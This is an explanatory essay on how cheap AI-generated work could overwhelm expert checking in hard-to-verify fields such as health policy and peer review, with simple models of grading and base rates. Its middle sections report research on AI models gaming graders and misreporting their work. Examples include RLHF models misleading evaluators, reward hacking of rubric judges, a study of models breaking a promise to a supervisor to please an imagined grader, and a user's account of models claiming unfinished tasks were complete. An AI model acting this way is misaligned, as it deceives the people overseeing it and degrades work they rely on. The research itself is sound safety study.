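# How AI-generated low-quality content could overwhelm verification in hard-to-check domains

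## What the problem is and what makes a claim hard to check

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can write research papers, policy reports, peer reviews and arguments much faster than people can establish whether those texts are right. Most expert fields already have people whose job includes catching plausible but mistaken work, such as referees, editors, auditors and opposing lawyers. But their pace of work suited a time when a competent-looking document took weeks to produce. If such documents now take almost no effort, the people who check them may fall so far behind that people in a field can no longer tell sound work from plausible errors. Fields without a quick test of correctness, such as public policy and much of health research, are most at risk.

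A county health officer deciding whether to keep funding a programme against teenage pregnancy might ask an AI research tool for an analysis and, within minutes, receive ten pages with effect sizes, a recommendation and forty references. That timing is realistic, since the similar tool described in *Towards Verifiable Multimodal Deep Research* (2026) took an average of 459 seconds for its slowest stage, searching the web and reading the results.

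To check the ten pages, someone has to find each reference, read enough of it to see whether it supports the sentence that cites it, judge whether the study was any good, and work out what the analysis left out. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, note that a report by an AI research agent may contain hundreds of claims and that a single one can take hours to verify. Even if a report had only a hundred claims, of which ninety took five minutes each and ten took three hours each, checking it would take 37.5 hours, a full working week. Length is a poor guide to how long checking will take. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) points out that a brief answer may rest on an assumption that takes days to investigate, while a long summary of familiar material may be quick to check.

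Spending that time doesn't guarantee a right answer either. Huang and colleagues recruited PhD-level specialists in fields such as public health and environmental engineering and had them check AI reports written in answer to their own questions, in areas where they had published. The researchers hid some claims they already knew to be right or wrong among those to be checked. Working unaided, the specialists judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Four in five of those claims contained a planted error, so the score mainly reflects how well experts catch mistakes in their own field, not how many mistakes a typical report contains. The specialists reached 90.9% after four rounds in which AI agents disputed the existing verdicts with evidence and the specialists ruled on each dispute, so finding the relevant evidence seems to have been harder for them than judging it.

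### A chain of four claims

The worry about a whole field rests on four claims, and it fails if any one of them is false.

1. The number of documents that ask for expert attention goes up. It need not: journals and agencies could cap what they accept, and authors could use AI to improve the same number of papers.
2. The cost of checking each document does not fall as fast as the number rises. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, gives the condition: filtering holds up only while the cost of checking one item, multiplied by the number of items, stays within what the community can spend. Reliable AI checkers could keep it there.
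3. Good and bad documents look alike on a quick reading. If careless work were obvious, editors could discard it in seconds and volume would matter little.
4. People use unchecked documents anyway. A report that nobody believes or acts on does little harm.

Decisions are sometimes made before the evidence for them is checked. In June 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) told federally funded teenage pregnancy prevention programmes to focus on abstinence and "body literacy", and cancelled 53 of 66 active grants, according to Common Dreams' *Federal Judge Blocks Trump and RFK Effort to Get More Teens Pregnant*. Local governments and health organisations sued. An expert witness looked up the seven articles HHS had cited and found that two appeared not to exist and three others were not in the journals HHS named, according to HealthDay's *Community Health Grants Spared For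 Now* (2026). Judge Christopher Cooper suspended the new rules and called such references a hallmark of AI-generated citations, although he did not find that HHS had used AI, as 24sata's *Nova sramota Kennedyjeva ministarstva* stresses. His order did not restore the cancelled grants, worth about $67 million.

### Slop, verification and ground truth

People commonly call bad AI output slop. Merriam-Webster made it the word of the year for 2025 and defined it as low-quality digital content, usually produced in quantity with AI, according to Fortune's *The word of the year is slop, Merriam-Webster says* (2025). Li and Banks (2026), in *Defective, Amplified, Contested*, read 516 Reddit posts and comments about slop and found users disputing which AI content deserves the label. Kommers, Duede and colleagues (2026), in *Why Slop Matters*, define slop by a family resemblance: it shows superficial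 competence, takes far less effort to make than it would without AI, and lends itself to mass production.

For the problem of checking, it is more useful to define slop narrowly, as AI output that looks competent on a quick reading but is wrong, empty or unsupported. Sharp, in *In the age of AI, we must double down on the skills*, describes scientific slop as material that seems relevant and plausible at first glance but has nothing of value underneath. The narrower definition leaves out most of the viral images and videos that made the word popular, since someone watching a cartoon cat has nothing to verify. Kommers and colleagues defend some of that content, arguing that people want more niche entertainment than human artists can supply, and they may well be right.

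Slop differs from disinformation, which is false content that somebody spreads in order to deceive. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished the liar, who cares what the truth is and hides it, from the bullshitter, who does not care either way. Slop requires neither, and much of it can come from people who would have liked the text to be true but did not check. Ma similarly includes negligent and low-effort papers that fall short of fraud in what he calls epistemic pollution, the build-up of unreliable but legitimate-looking work in the scientific record. He says it reaches mainstream venues as well as disreputable ones.

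Proving that AI wrote a paragraph does not establish whether it is true, or whether readers will consider it slop. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) observes that readers can see human writing as slop and often don't see AI text that way.

Settling that is the job of verification, or checking: the work of establishing whether a claim is true or supported. Ma breaks the work down. A checker has to

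- identify the central claims and find the evidence for each;
- recover the assumptions behind the argument, including those the author never stated;
- confirm that the evidence does support the claims;
- judge whether the methods suited the question;
- keep track of limitations and contradictions that qualify the conclusion.

Confirming that a reference exists is a very small part of checking a claim. *CompareDR* (2026), a study of how to grade AI research reports, gives an example from a report on removing alcohol from wine. The report described the equipment and operating conditions of one process, the spinning cone column, but cited evidence about a different process called GoLo. The evidence was real, so only a reader who opened it and knew the difference between the two processes would have noticed the mismatch.

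Ground truth is the fact or outcome that eventually settles whether a claim was right. A forecast of tomorrow's weather can be checked tomorrow. Often, though, the ground truth exists but is out of reach. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk on training AI systems, describes a ground truth that is "out there somewhere" while researchers have to build substitutes for it. Some claims, such as the claim that a policy is fair, may have no ground truth.

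### Is checking easier than producing?

In January 2013 the Italian programmer Alberto Brandolini remarked that refuting bullshit takes an order of magnitude more energy than producing it, a maxim now known as Brandolini's law. The factor of ten is not a measurement, and the essay *Brandolini's Law* treats the maxim as a general observation with exceptions. It prefers a weaker version, that nonsense often takes more effort to refute than to create. In individual cases the gap can be far larger than tenfold. Jeff Yates, who covers disinformation for Radio-Canada, spent three days checking a COVID-19 video that had taken 15 minutes to make.

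But an equally common belief is that checking is the easy part, and good examples support it. Filling in a sudoku may take half an hour, while checking that every row, column and box of the finished grid contains the digits 1 to 9 takes a minute or two. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes trial and error, but confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. Computer scientists use the name NP for, roughly, the class of problems where a fast procedure can check any proposed solution. Jan Leike, an AI safety researcher, thinks the pattern extends much further. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, an audience member offered the example of digital signing keys, which are hard to generate although anyone can verify them, and Leike replied that he would claim the same for academic research.

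The two beliefs conflict less than they seem to, because they compare checking with different kinds of production. Brandolini's remark is that verifying a claim takes much more effort than producing a plausible one, while Leike's is that it takes less effort than producing a sound one. Both can be true. In expert fields, plausible work also used to take a lot of effort, since even a bad paper required training and time. AI has cut that effort to almost nothing, and in Ma's judgement the effort needed for verification has not fallen to a comparable degree.

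Leike's inequality can fail too. A checker can verify a sudoku solution from the grid alone, but checking a policy analysis requires evidence from other documents, data sets, and sometimes people's unwritten knowledge. Claims that something doesn't exist are harder to check even in sudoku. The checker can confirm that a grid is a solution by reading it, but has to search to confirm that the puzzle has no second solution. Checking a claim like "No study has found harm" also requires a search.

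Doing a piece of work also teaches people how to check it. *benchmarking real work*, a proposal for testing AI systems on software tasks, relies on the fact that an engineer who has just finished a task can grade another attempt at it with far less effort than someone new to the task. A human author who spent a month on an analysis has the same kind of knowledge and can answer a referee's questions from memory. When an AI system writes the analysis in minutes, there may be no one with that knowledge, in which case every checker has to start from scratch.

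### What makes a claim hard to check

A sudoku grid can be checked with a decision procedure, a fixed series of steps that always ends in a correct yes or no. No such procedure exists for a claim like "this evidence justifies ending the programme", so two careful checkers can both follow good practice and still reach different judgements.

Slow feedback makes the problem worse because errors persist until something contradicts them. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) recall that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves, without supporting evidence. Physicists abandoned the idea because Michelson and Morley could run an experiment in 1887 and Einstein could offer a better theory in 1905. Bowkis and colleagues argue that repeated testing works well in physics but less well in psychology,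 where researchers can seldom verify a hypothesis with high confidence. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* suggests that in parts of AI safety research, the outcome that would settle a question may be unsafe to observe.

Some claims are easy for people with inside knowledge to check but nearly impossible for everyone else. Constantin (2026), in *KPMG pulled its AI report*, writes that KPMG, the accounting and consulting firm, withdrew a report on AI agents after several organisations, including the bank UBS and Britain's National Health Service, said its claims about their use of AI were untrue. Staff at those organisations could recognise the errors, but ordinary readers had no access to the facts. Cost can also prevent checking, even when nothing is secret. Almost nobody can afford to repeat a clinical trial with ten thousand patients.

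Claims are also hard to check when experts disagree. Lawyers have a saying, Gibson's law, that for every PhD there is an equal and opposite PhD. Where this is true, a second opinion may add to the disagreement instead of resolving it, and someone defending a weak analysis can always cite a reputable school of thought that supports it.

Omissions are also hard to check, because finding them means redoing the literature search. Suppose the health officer's ten pages describe six studies accurately but leave out the four that found no effect. A checker who goes through the text line by line will find nothing wrong, because every sentence is true and every reference is correct. Huang and colleagues criticise automated fact-checkers on similar grounds: a tool that checks only whether the cited source supports the claim will accept a source that is outdated, disputed or cherry-picked.

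A conclusion that rests on many pieces of evidence is hard to check because the checker must know how the pieces depend on one another. Suppose a reader starts with even odds on whether a programme works, and ten studies each favour "it works" by two to one. If the studies are independent, the odds multiply to 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1, a probability of 99.9%. If all ten reuse one data set and amount to a single study, the odds are only 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. A report that multiplies the odds in the second case will be far too confident, even if each study is correct and fairly described. Bowkis and colleagues regard weighing correlated evidence as one of the hardest research tasks to supervise.

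### From crisp tasks to fuzzy ones

AI researchers describe much of this with the terms "crisp" and "fuzzy". Bowkis and colleagues, following Leike, call a task crisp if it has clear criteria for success and experts reliably agree on the right answer, as in proving a theorem. They call a task fuzzy if it lacks clear criteria and reasonable experts may disagree, as they do about what a research paper implies.

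Some fuzzy tasks are easy to check. Nobody can write down exact rules for what counts as a bus in a photograph, yet people recognise one at once. Bowkis and colleagues therefore single out hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, those where human judgement is also systematically flawed. A claim can also be hard to check even though its criterion is clear. "The county's birth rate will halve by 2060" has a clear criterion, but it doesn't help anyone who has to check the claim now. The practical question is whether a field is a hard-to-check domain, meaning one where nobody can settle correctness quickly, cheaply and to the satisfaction of most experts.

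The table lists eight fields roughly from easiest to hardest to check. The order reflects typical claims, and neighbouring rows could trade places.

| Field | Usual test, and how long it takes | An easier claim | A harder claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A program checks every step; seconds to hours | This theorem follows from these axioms | The formal statement captures the question people meant |
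| Computer code | Engineers run it against tests; minutes to days | The function sorts a list | The design will still suit its users in five years |
| Short-range forecasts | The event happens or does not; days to months | The central bank will raise rates in March | It will do so because of wage growth |
| Laboratory science | Another team repeats the experiment; weeks to years | The compound kills these cells in a dish | It does so by the proposed mechanism |
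| Observational health research | Rival analyses and, if possible, a trial; years | People who take the supplement live longer | They live longer because of it |
| History | Scholars compare the surviving documents; years, often without an end | The minister signed the order on this date | The order caused the revolt |
| Philosophy | Logic tests the inference; no agreed test for the premises | The conclusion follows from the premises | The premises are true |
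| Long-range strategy | Events test it once; decades | The plan fits the stated budget | It will work better than the alternatives |

Proofs written in Lean, a language for computer-checkable mathematics, are at the top of the table because a program can confirm every step, whether a person or an AI system wrote it. Observational health research ranks below laboratory science because researchers can only observe what people do, not assign them to do it. People who take a supplement may also exercise more and smoke less, and statisticians can adjust only for the differences they have measured. Long-term strategy is at the bottom because a strategy that fails after thirty years may still have been the best one available, and nobody can observe how the alternatives would have turned out.

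The last two columns matter as much as the order because every field contains both claims that a competent outsider can settle in an afternoon and claims that its leading experts will argue over for their whole careers. A single document usually mixes the two, as the HHS grant notices did. One expert witness could use a library catalogue to check whether the seven cited articles exist. Judging whether abstinence-only programmes reduce teenage pregnancy requires weighing many evaluations of differing quality, in different places and age groups. If all seven references had been genuine, that question would have been just as hard to answer, and the notices would have looked more convincing.

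This affects which failures become public. South Africa withdrew a draft national AI policy in April 2026 after critics found that AI had invented at least six of its 67 sources. The European Union's cybersecurity agency published a report in which 26 of 492 footnotes were wrong. iAfrica's *South Africa Joins Growing List of Governments Embarrassed by AI Hallucinations* describes both cases. In each, an outsider could find the reported faults by looking up a reference. An analysis that cited real sources but weighed the evidence badly would be much less likely to make the news. Counting such scandals therefore gives a fair idea of how often people find fake citations, but almost no idea of how often AI-written analyses reach the wrong conclusion.

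## Why AI errors look convincing where checks are weak

Developers train AI systems by scoring their attempts at tasks, so the errors that remain after training tend to be the ones the scoring missed. A good test of correctness misses few errors. Without such a test, the score depends on someone's impression of the work, and training can favour mistakes that look convincing.

### How training rewards output

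A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large collection of text. This teaches it many facts, and also the style of a medical review or a court filing, which it can reproduce whether or not the content is right. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The model writes several attempts at a task, a grader scores each one, and the training software adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. This process repeats with new tasks.

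A program can grade mathematics and code automatically by comparing the model's final answer with a known one, or by running its code on test cases that engineers wrote. A wrong answer gets no credit, even if the explanation around it is well written.

No program can grade a policy analysis this way, so developers rely on judgement instead. Human raters compare pairs of answers and say which is better. A second model, the reward model, is trained to predict their choices and then grades the main model's attempts, because having people read every attempt would cost too much. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In newer variants, another language model grades the answers, often using a rubric, which is a checklist of what a good answer should contain.

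*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) distinguishes three easily confused properties of an answer: whether it is correct, whether a person with limited time approves of it, and whether the reward model scores it highly. Training raises the reward model's score, and correctness improves only to the extent that it correlates with that score.

Suppose raters have ten minutes to compare two versions of the health officer's analysis. One reports that four of the ten studies found no effect and draws a cautious conclusion. The other omits those four and firmly recommends the programme. If most raters prefer the second because it is clearer, training will make such omissions more common, even though no rater meant to reward them. Raters' opinions, as well as their haste, can distort training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, a 2026 conference paper, explains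 how a reward model can learn from raters' choices that agreement is good, and how training then makes the main model more likely to accept a false premise.

### Choosing the best of 100 drafts

Selection alone can produce overrated work, even when the judge isn't generous on average. Suppose an AI system writes 100 drafts of an analysis and a judge keeps the one with the highest score. The drafts' true quality follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1. The judge's score is the true quality plus a judging error, which also follows a bell curve, averages 0 and is unrelated to quality. The table gives the winning draft's average results for three judges.

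| Standard deviation of the judging error | Winner's score | Winner's true quality | Overrating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a perfect judge) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 5.6 | 1.1 | 4.5 |

The worst judge's winner gets twice the score of the middle judge's winner but has half the quality. A draft picked at random would not be overrated on average, but the top-scoring draft of 100 is likely to have had a large error in its favour. The larger the errors, the more they determine which draft wins.

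If the error has standard deviation *s*, the winner's true quality averages 2.51/√(1 + *s*²), where 2.51 is the average highest value among 100 draws from a standard bell curve. The overrating averages *s*² times that quality, so quality makes up 80% of the winner's score when *s* is 0.5 and only 20% when *s* is 2. Writing more drafts doesn't change those shares. With 10,000 drafts and the worst judge (*s* = 2), the winner's average quality rises from 1.1 to 1.7, while the overrating rises from 4.5 to 6.9.

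Training differs from this example in two ways. First, random errors tend to cancel out over many thousands of scored attempts, but a consistent bias keeps pushing in one direction. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models an AI judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise, and lists biases towards long answers, flattering answers and answers that include assurances of their own quality. Second, quality in the example never falls as the number of drafts grows, but in training it can fall if the easiest way to gain points makes the work worse. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score rises without the improvement it was supposed to measure.

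### What experiments on training found

Wen and colleagues tested the effect on people. In one task, the model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. In the other, it wrote a short program. Both tasks had reliable answers that the evaluators could not see. Thirty-five experienced readers checked the passage answers, with three minutes for each question. Ten students with programming experience checked the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run them on their own test cases. The evaluators judged 250 questions per task without knowing whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

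For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one built from judgements of similar arguments and the other from chatbot users' general preferences. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because students in a pilot study mostly wrote a few simple tests themselves.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Share of all judgements that were wrong, before and after | Share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before and after |
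|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely changed. Before training, the model sometimes invented nonsensical evidence or switched from defending one answer to defending the other. Afterwards, its arguments were consistent and its invented statistics persuaded people. Its faulty programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the students wrote. The students spent slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds against 540), so they were not putting in less effort.

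When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the original reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself. The percentages are out of date, since the models were small even for 2024. Evaluators also had only three minutes, too little time to read the passages in full, so they would presumably have done better with more.

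Later experiments with other models and graders showed similar effects. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%. On a test called Marketplace, RLHF also increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements).

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used different graders to train the same starting model, one of the same class as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, on competition-style maths problems. With an answer checker as grader, the model's accuracy on new problems peaked at 77.3%. With a weaker AI model as judge, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while the judge's scores kept rising. Adding an AI critic that argued against each solution raised the peak to 74.7% and prevented most of the later decline.

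The peaks differ modestly, by under five points. The decline is more worrying for hard-to-check domains. Kenton and colleagues could see it because they had an answer key. A developer without one would see only the judge's scores and would have reason to think the model was still improving.

Medical questions often lack an answer key, but developers can grade the answers with rubrics instead. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found that a weak grader often ticked rubric items that an answer did not satisfy, for instance when an item required two things and the answer contained only one. Early in a model's training on medical questions, three stronger AI judges unanimously rejected 39% of the items that the model had newly gained credit for, and by the end they rejected 65%. When a stronger grader was used in training, the figure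 stayed between 15% and 21%.

But the stronger grader did not improve the answers overall. The three judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of medical questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they did not. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also less accurate, less relevant and much longer. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, such as a fact or a disclaimer, which are much easier to list than every way an answer could mislead. The judges were AI models too and may miss the same flaws as the graders, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the general pattern.

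The known remedies only partly work. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reduces the problem by leaving out a random part of the rubric at each training step, so the scoring criteria keep changing. Letting the judge reason at length before scoring does not eliminate the problem either. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* that models trained under such judges could still earn high scores with poor answers.

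A model can do all this without representing its grader, because habits that happen to score well are enough. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model changes its behaviour according to what it has learned about the grader's preferences. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in a training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other's said the reverse.

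Each copy was then given a coding task and had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although it could complete the task only by breaking that promise. The late version broke it 87% of the time if the documents had described a grader that rewarded completion, and 9% of the time if they had described one that rewarded honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result. The grader's influence also grew over training, even on trivial choices such as which quotation marks to use in code, while the relative influence of users, company leadership and the law changed much less.

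The result matters for hard-to-check work because a model that does what it expects the grader to reward has less incentive to be careful about anything the grader can't see. But Højmark and colleagues studied a single training run, mostly with short coding tasks, and the versions they tested had not had the safety training a released product would get.

### Overselling in everyday use

Greenblatt (2026) used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 for large research and programming tasks. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, he reports that the models often stopped early, claimed to have finished, and played down or failed to mention problems. The parts they skipped were usually tricky ones whose absence was hard to notice.

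Greenblatt once asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of handling simultaneous tasks. It wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program running on the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they tested hadn't changed, and Opus 4.5 described the leftover code in its summary as a way of preserving compatibility. When Greenblatt asked directly whether it had made the conversion, it said it had not.

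He suspects this began in training, where the grading of hard-to-check tasks may have rewarded models for skipping the parts where they could visibly fail. He doesn't think the models were deliberately sabotaging his work. Having AI reviewers look for such problems helped, although persuasive write-ups sometimes misled the reviewers too.

Greenblatt bases his account mainly on his own use of two models, and partly on what other people told him. He pushed the models to their limits on unusual tasks, often with little supervision, and he expects people doing ordinary programming to run into these problems much less. His account is good evidence that the behaviour occurs, but it can't show how common it is.

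In April 2026 he estimated that, on tasks as demanding for future models as his were for the models he used, there was about a 70% chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year and about a 45% chance that it would be virtually eliminated. But he thought similar behaviour was very likely to persist on tasks where experts often disagree and no program can test the result. He uses the name "Slopolis" for a future in which the main safety problem is that highly capable AI systems produce poor work that looks good, in the fields where people find it hardest to tell.

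### Definite answers and open questions

AI systems have become very good at tasks with definite answers. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, correctly answered 49 of the 50 physics calculations in the TheoPhysEval benchmark, and AI agents have beaten human experts at speeding up the training of small language models, a task where a program measures the result. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that progress on such tasks has been rapid, but see a "growing chasm" between these tasks and open-ended ones.

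Kapoor and Narayanan's main evidence is an experiment they ran with others, reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 were given the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The researchers who had written those papers then reviewed the results as if for a leading conference. The agents had done all the engineering without help, but the reviewers firmly rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested their ideas on small or artificial data sets and presented the inconclusive results as real findings. When AI reviewers pointed out weaknesses along the way, the agents mostly added caveats instead of redesigning the research. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in much the same way.

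The experiment is better evidence that a gap exists than that it is growing. Showing growth would take repeated measurements, which Kapoor and colleagues plan to make. Two papers are also a small sample, the reviewers knew they were reading AI-written work, and stronger models have come out since.

These papers did not look convincing either. The reviewers found them dense and unclear, and spotted their problems without much difficulty. But the reviewers had spent months on the same questions, so they had knowledge that most checkers lack. Kirgis and colleagues did not test whether a referee with only a few hours would have spotted the same problems.

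### Which errors would better models remove?

If AI models keep improving, they will probably make fewer errors of many kinds. Developers can write automatic tests for invented references, miscopied figures, arithmetic slips and code that crashes, and use those tests in training. Better graders also help. In the experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, a stronger grader gave far less undeserved credit and roughly halved the loss of overall quality. Similarly, replacing the worst judge with the middle one improves the choice among 100 drafts.

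Good habits might also carry over from tasks developers can check to tasks they can't. A model that has learned to look for gaps in a proof may also look for gaps in a policy analysis. Greenblatt thinks that if developers relied on general methods for encouraging this transfer, they would probably solve most or all of the problem, provided the models weren't scheming against them. He worries that companies will instead collect better training data for commercially valuable tasks that are fairly easy to check, which would do little to improve performance on other tasks.

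The errors most likely to remain after training are those that graders also miss. They include leaving out studies that found no effect, treating ten papers on one data set as ten independent findings, and relying on a false assumption that most experts share. A more capable model may make these mistakes less often. But if graders can't tell when it has made one, training doesn't directly discourage the mistake and may reward the model for making the result more persuasive.

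A judge can also overrate better work by as much as before. Suppose a new model raises the true quality of all 100 drafts by 1, and the worst judge still picks the winner. The winner's quality rises from 1.1 to 2.1, but the judge still overrates it by 4.5.

AI models may also seem to improve more than they have. Suppose that out of 100 reports, 30 contain a fault that a quick reading would catch and another 10 contain a fault that it would miss. A better model cuts the 30 to 3 and the 10 to 5. Half as many faults now get past readers, but the faults they notice have fallen by 90%. An office that cut its checking by 90% to match would be assuming that the hidden faults had fallen just as much, when they had only halved.

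## How volume defeats a fixed amount of checking

An office that keeps checking the same amount can fall behind if the number of documents grows. Its checking budget is the expert time, money and computing it can use for verification in a given period. The effect of a surge in documents on a fixed budget depends on how much of the budget each check uses, how many of the new documents are sound, and whether checkers are allowed to skip any.

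### What one check costs

Referees judge whether a paper is new, whether it matters and whether its evidence supports its claims. Ma argues that this last judgment, of validity, often takes the most work. A referee who knows the field can form a first impression of novelty and importance from the abstract and a figure, but must follow the argument through its methods, assumptions and evidence to judge validity.

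Ma attributes much of the work of checking to prose. An author has in mind something like a network of claims, each linked to evidence and assumptions, and some of those links are lost when the network is written as a sequence of sentences. The author leaves out assumptions that would be tedious to list, shows that one claim depends on another with only a "therefore", and admits a limitation near the end without returning to the earlier claims it weakens. Each checker then has to rebuild the network from the text.

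*VEX-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared the cost of writing false news articles, deliberately obtained from seven AI models, with the cost of checking them. Writing an article cost 1.45 US cents on average. Having an AI agent check it with web searches cost 17.86 cents, about 12 times as much. The ratio ranged from 3.6 for the most expensive model to 169 for the cheapest. Nearly all of the variation came from the cost of writing, because checking always cost between 15 and 22 cents. The figures don't cover human checkers or accidental errors in long reports. The agent also couldn't settle some claims, because they needed an expert or unpublished data.

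A high ratio doesn't overwhelm anyone by itself. At 18 cents each, $1,000 pays for about 5,600 checks, which may be plenty. Expert time is much scarcer. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) allows two hours for a proper review of a machine-learning paper. At that rate, with three reviews per paper, the 2026 round of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, needed about 184,000 hours of reviewing. Twice as many papers would need twice as many hours, however little the papers cost to write.

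*AI-Augmented Research* (Kuhle, 2026) turns the cost-ratio argument into an economic model. In the model, authors gain from a longer publication list even if nobody reads the papers, so the number of papers grows in proportion to 1/*w*, where *w* is the cost of writing. Readers have total attention *A* and each check uses *k* of it, so they can check *A*/*k* papers. Once attention runs short, the share of papers they check is roughly proportional to *A* × *w*/*k*. If AI cuts the cost of writing to a tenth, each check must also take a tenth of the attention to keep that share steady. The share would rise if the attention needed per check fell faster than the cost of writing.

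The number of papers may not grow in proportion to how much easier AI makes them to write, though. Real authors also need ideas, data and laboratory time, which AI may not make ten times easier to get. If the number of papers only doubled, halving the work per check would be enough to keep up.

### More unsound submissions make a pass worth less

A hypothetical journal receives 1,000 submissions, of which 300 are sound. Its reviewers pass 80% of the sound papers (240) and 20% of the unsound ones (140), so 63% of the papers that pass are sound. This percentage is the predictive value of a pass, the probability that an item is sound given that it passed the check.

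Then 9,000 more submissions arrive, all unsound. Even if the reviewers check them all as accurately as before, they now pass 1,940 unsound papers along with the same 240 sound ones. The share of passed papers that are sound falls to 11%.

In general, if a share *p* of submissions is sound, and reviewers pass a fraction *s* of the sound papers and *u* of the unsound ones, the predictive value is

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*u*).

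Passing review multiplies the odds that a paper is sound by *s*/*u*, which is 4 here. The odds before review are 3 to 7 before the flood and 3 to 97 after it. For 63% of passed papers to be sound again, the reviewers would have to pass only one unsound paper in 69, instead of one in five, without rejecting any more of the sound ones.

The flood of papers can also crowd out sound work. If the journal has room for only 380 papers and picks them at random from the 2,180 that passed, it will publish about 42 sound papers instead of 240. An editor who could tell which of the passing papers were better would publish more of the sound ones.

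But the damage in this example comes from the lower share of sound papers, not from the number of submissions. If 30% of the 10,000 papers were sound, the predictive value would still be 63%, and the journal would have ten times as many sound papers to choose from. *A scoping review of simulation models of peer review* describes a simulation in which extra submissions improve a journal up to a saturation point and make it worse beyond that. So the effect depends largely on who sends the extra papers. If AI mainly helps careful researchers finish more of their projects, *p* need not fall.

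The example assumes, too optimistically, that reviewers stay equally accurate under ten times the load. *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review* (Bergstrom and Gross, 2026) models what happens when they don't. Authors in the model submit to a top journal if the chance of acceptance is worth the trouble. If acceptance is worth five times the trouble of submitting, any chance above 20% is enough. More submissions force editors to overwork their best reviewers or recruit less suitable ones, so decisions become less accurate. That gives weaker papers a better chance, which attracts more of them.

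Bergstrom and Gross derive this loop mathematically but do not estimate its size. Even a modest drop in reviewers' accuracy would matter, though. If the overloaded reviewers passed 70% of sound papers and 30% of unsound ones, the predictive value in the example would drop from 11% to 7%.

Peer review was already noisy before the flood of AI-generated papers. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two separate committees judge the same sample of papers, and as Arbuzov and colleagues recount, the second committee rejected about half of the papers the first had accepted. These experiments measured agreement rather than correctness, and the committees were also judging how interesting the papers were, so the results don't give values for *s* and *u*. But they suggest that many acceptances depend on which reviewers a paper gets.

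### Checking only part of a document

The base-rate example treats a review as a single verdict, but a reader without time to check every claim in a long report may check a few and trust the rest. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) works out how much the reader can learn from this partial check.

In their model a document contains *n* claims. A sound document has no false or unsupported claims, and an unsound one has *f* of them. The checker picks *b* claims at random and passes the document if all of them hold up. An unsound document gets through if the checker happens to miss every bad claim, and the probability of that is

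*q* = C(*n* − *f*, *b*) / C(*n*, *b*),

where C(*n*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* claims from *n*. If half of all documents are sound, the predictive value of a pass is 1/(1 + *q*). The table applies this to documents with two bad claims when the checker looks at five.

| Claims in the document | Chance that an unsound document passes | Predictive value of a pass | Checks needed for a predictive value of 80% |
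|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 82% | 5 |
| 20 | 55% | 64% | 10 |
| 40 | 76% | 57% | 20 |
| 80 | 88% | 53% | 40 |

The reader's confidence is 50% before any check, and for the longest document, five successful checks raise it by only three percentage points. Meanwhile, the share of all documents that pass rises from 61% to 94%, so a manager who watched only the pass rate would think quality was improving.

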